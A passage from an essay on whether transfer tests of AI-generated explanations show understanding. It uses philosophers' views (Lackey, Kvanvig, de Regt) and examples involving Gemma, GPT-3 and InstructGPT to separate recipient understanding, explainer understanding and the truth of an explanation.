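This defense works only if the new cases require the explanation. In the invented example, experimenters could have the user say goodbye. A chatbot that tries to keep the conversation going should still ask a question, but one that writes like a friendly tutor might just say goodbye. Experimenters could also test other abilities that philosophers associate with understanding, such as explaining the behavior in different words or saying what would change it. Most transfer tests measure only whether the recipient shows the behavior.

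### Who understands what

A pass may seem to show three separate things: that the recipient understands, that the explainer understands, and that the explanation is true of the source system. Any one of these can be false when the other two are true.

Success on varied new cases is evidence that the recipient understands the explanation, but it may still understand very little about the source system. For example, a model told to "answer in one sentence" can follow the instruction perfectly without learning why Gemma gives short answers when prompted with the invented word.

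The result is even weaker evidence about the explainer's understanding. Boyd mentions Jennifer Lackey's view that listeners learn from a speaker's words and not from what the speaker knows. If so, speakers can pass on things they don't know. GPT-3 may have done this when its stray phrase about a friend happened to make another model put sentences into the passive. A search procedure that tries thousands of explanations and keeps the one with the best score needs no understanding. Experimenters have to test the explainer itself to find out whether it understands, for example by asking it what the source system would do in cases not mentioned in the explanation.

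A passed test also doesn't show that the explanation is true, because a recipient can turn a false explanation into the right behavior. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn every error in a bad history book into a truth. Kvanvig thinks this reader could come to understand the history, while other philosophers object that nobody can gain understanding through such luck. Both sides would still consider the book bad. Similarly, a model given InstructGPT's faulty rule for plurals still wrote the correct plural, "lives".

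De Regt also allows for false explanations, since scientists often use idealized or fictional models to understand real systems. He concludes that the crucial condition for understanding is that a theory is intelligible, not that it is true. An explanation of a chatbot could likewise be wrong about how the chatbot works and still help people predict what it will do.

The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* objects that a just-so story can also be intelligible, consistent and in agreement with the observations. The claim that the invented chatbot tries to keep conversations going might be such a story. Anyone who believed it would expect questions at the end of the chatbot's answers, and would usually be right. They would be right just as often if the chatbot had only picked up a format common in its training examples and had no such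 aim.
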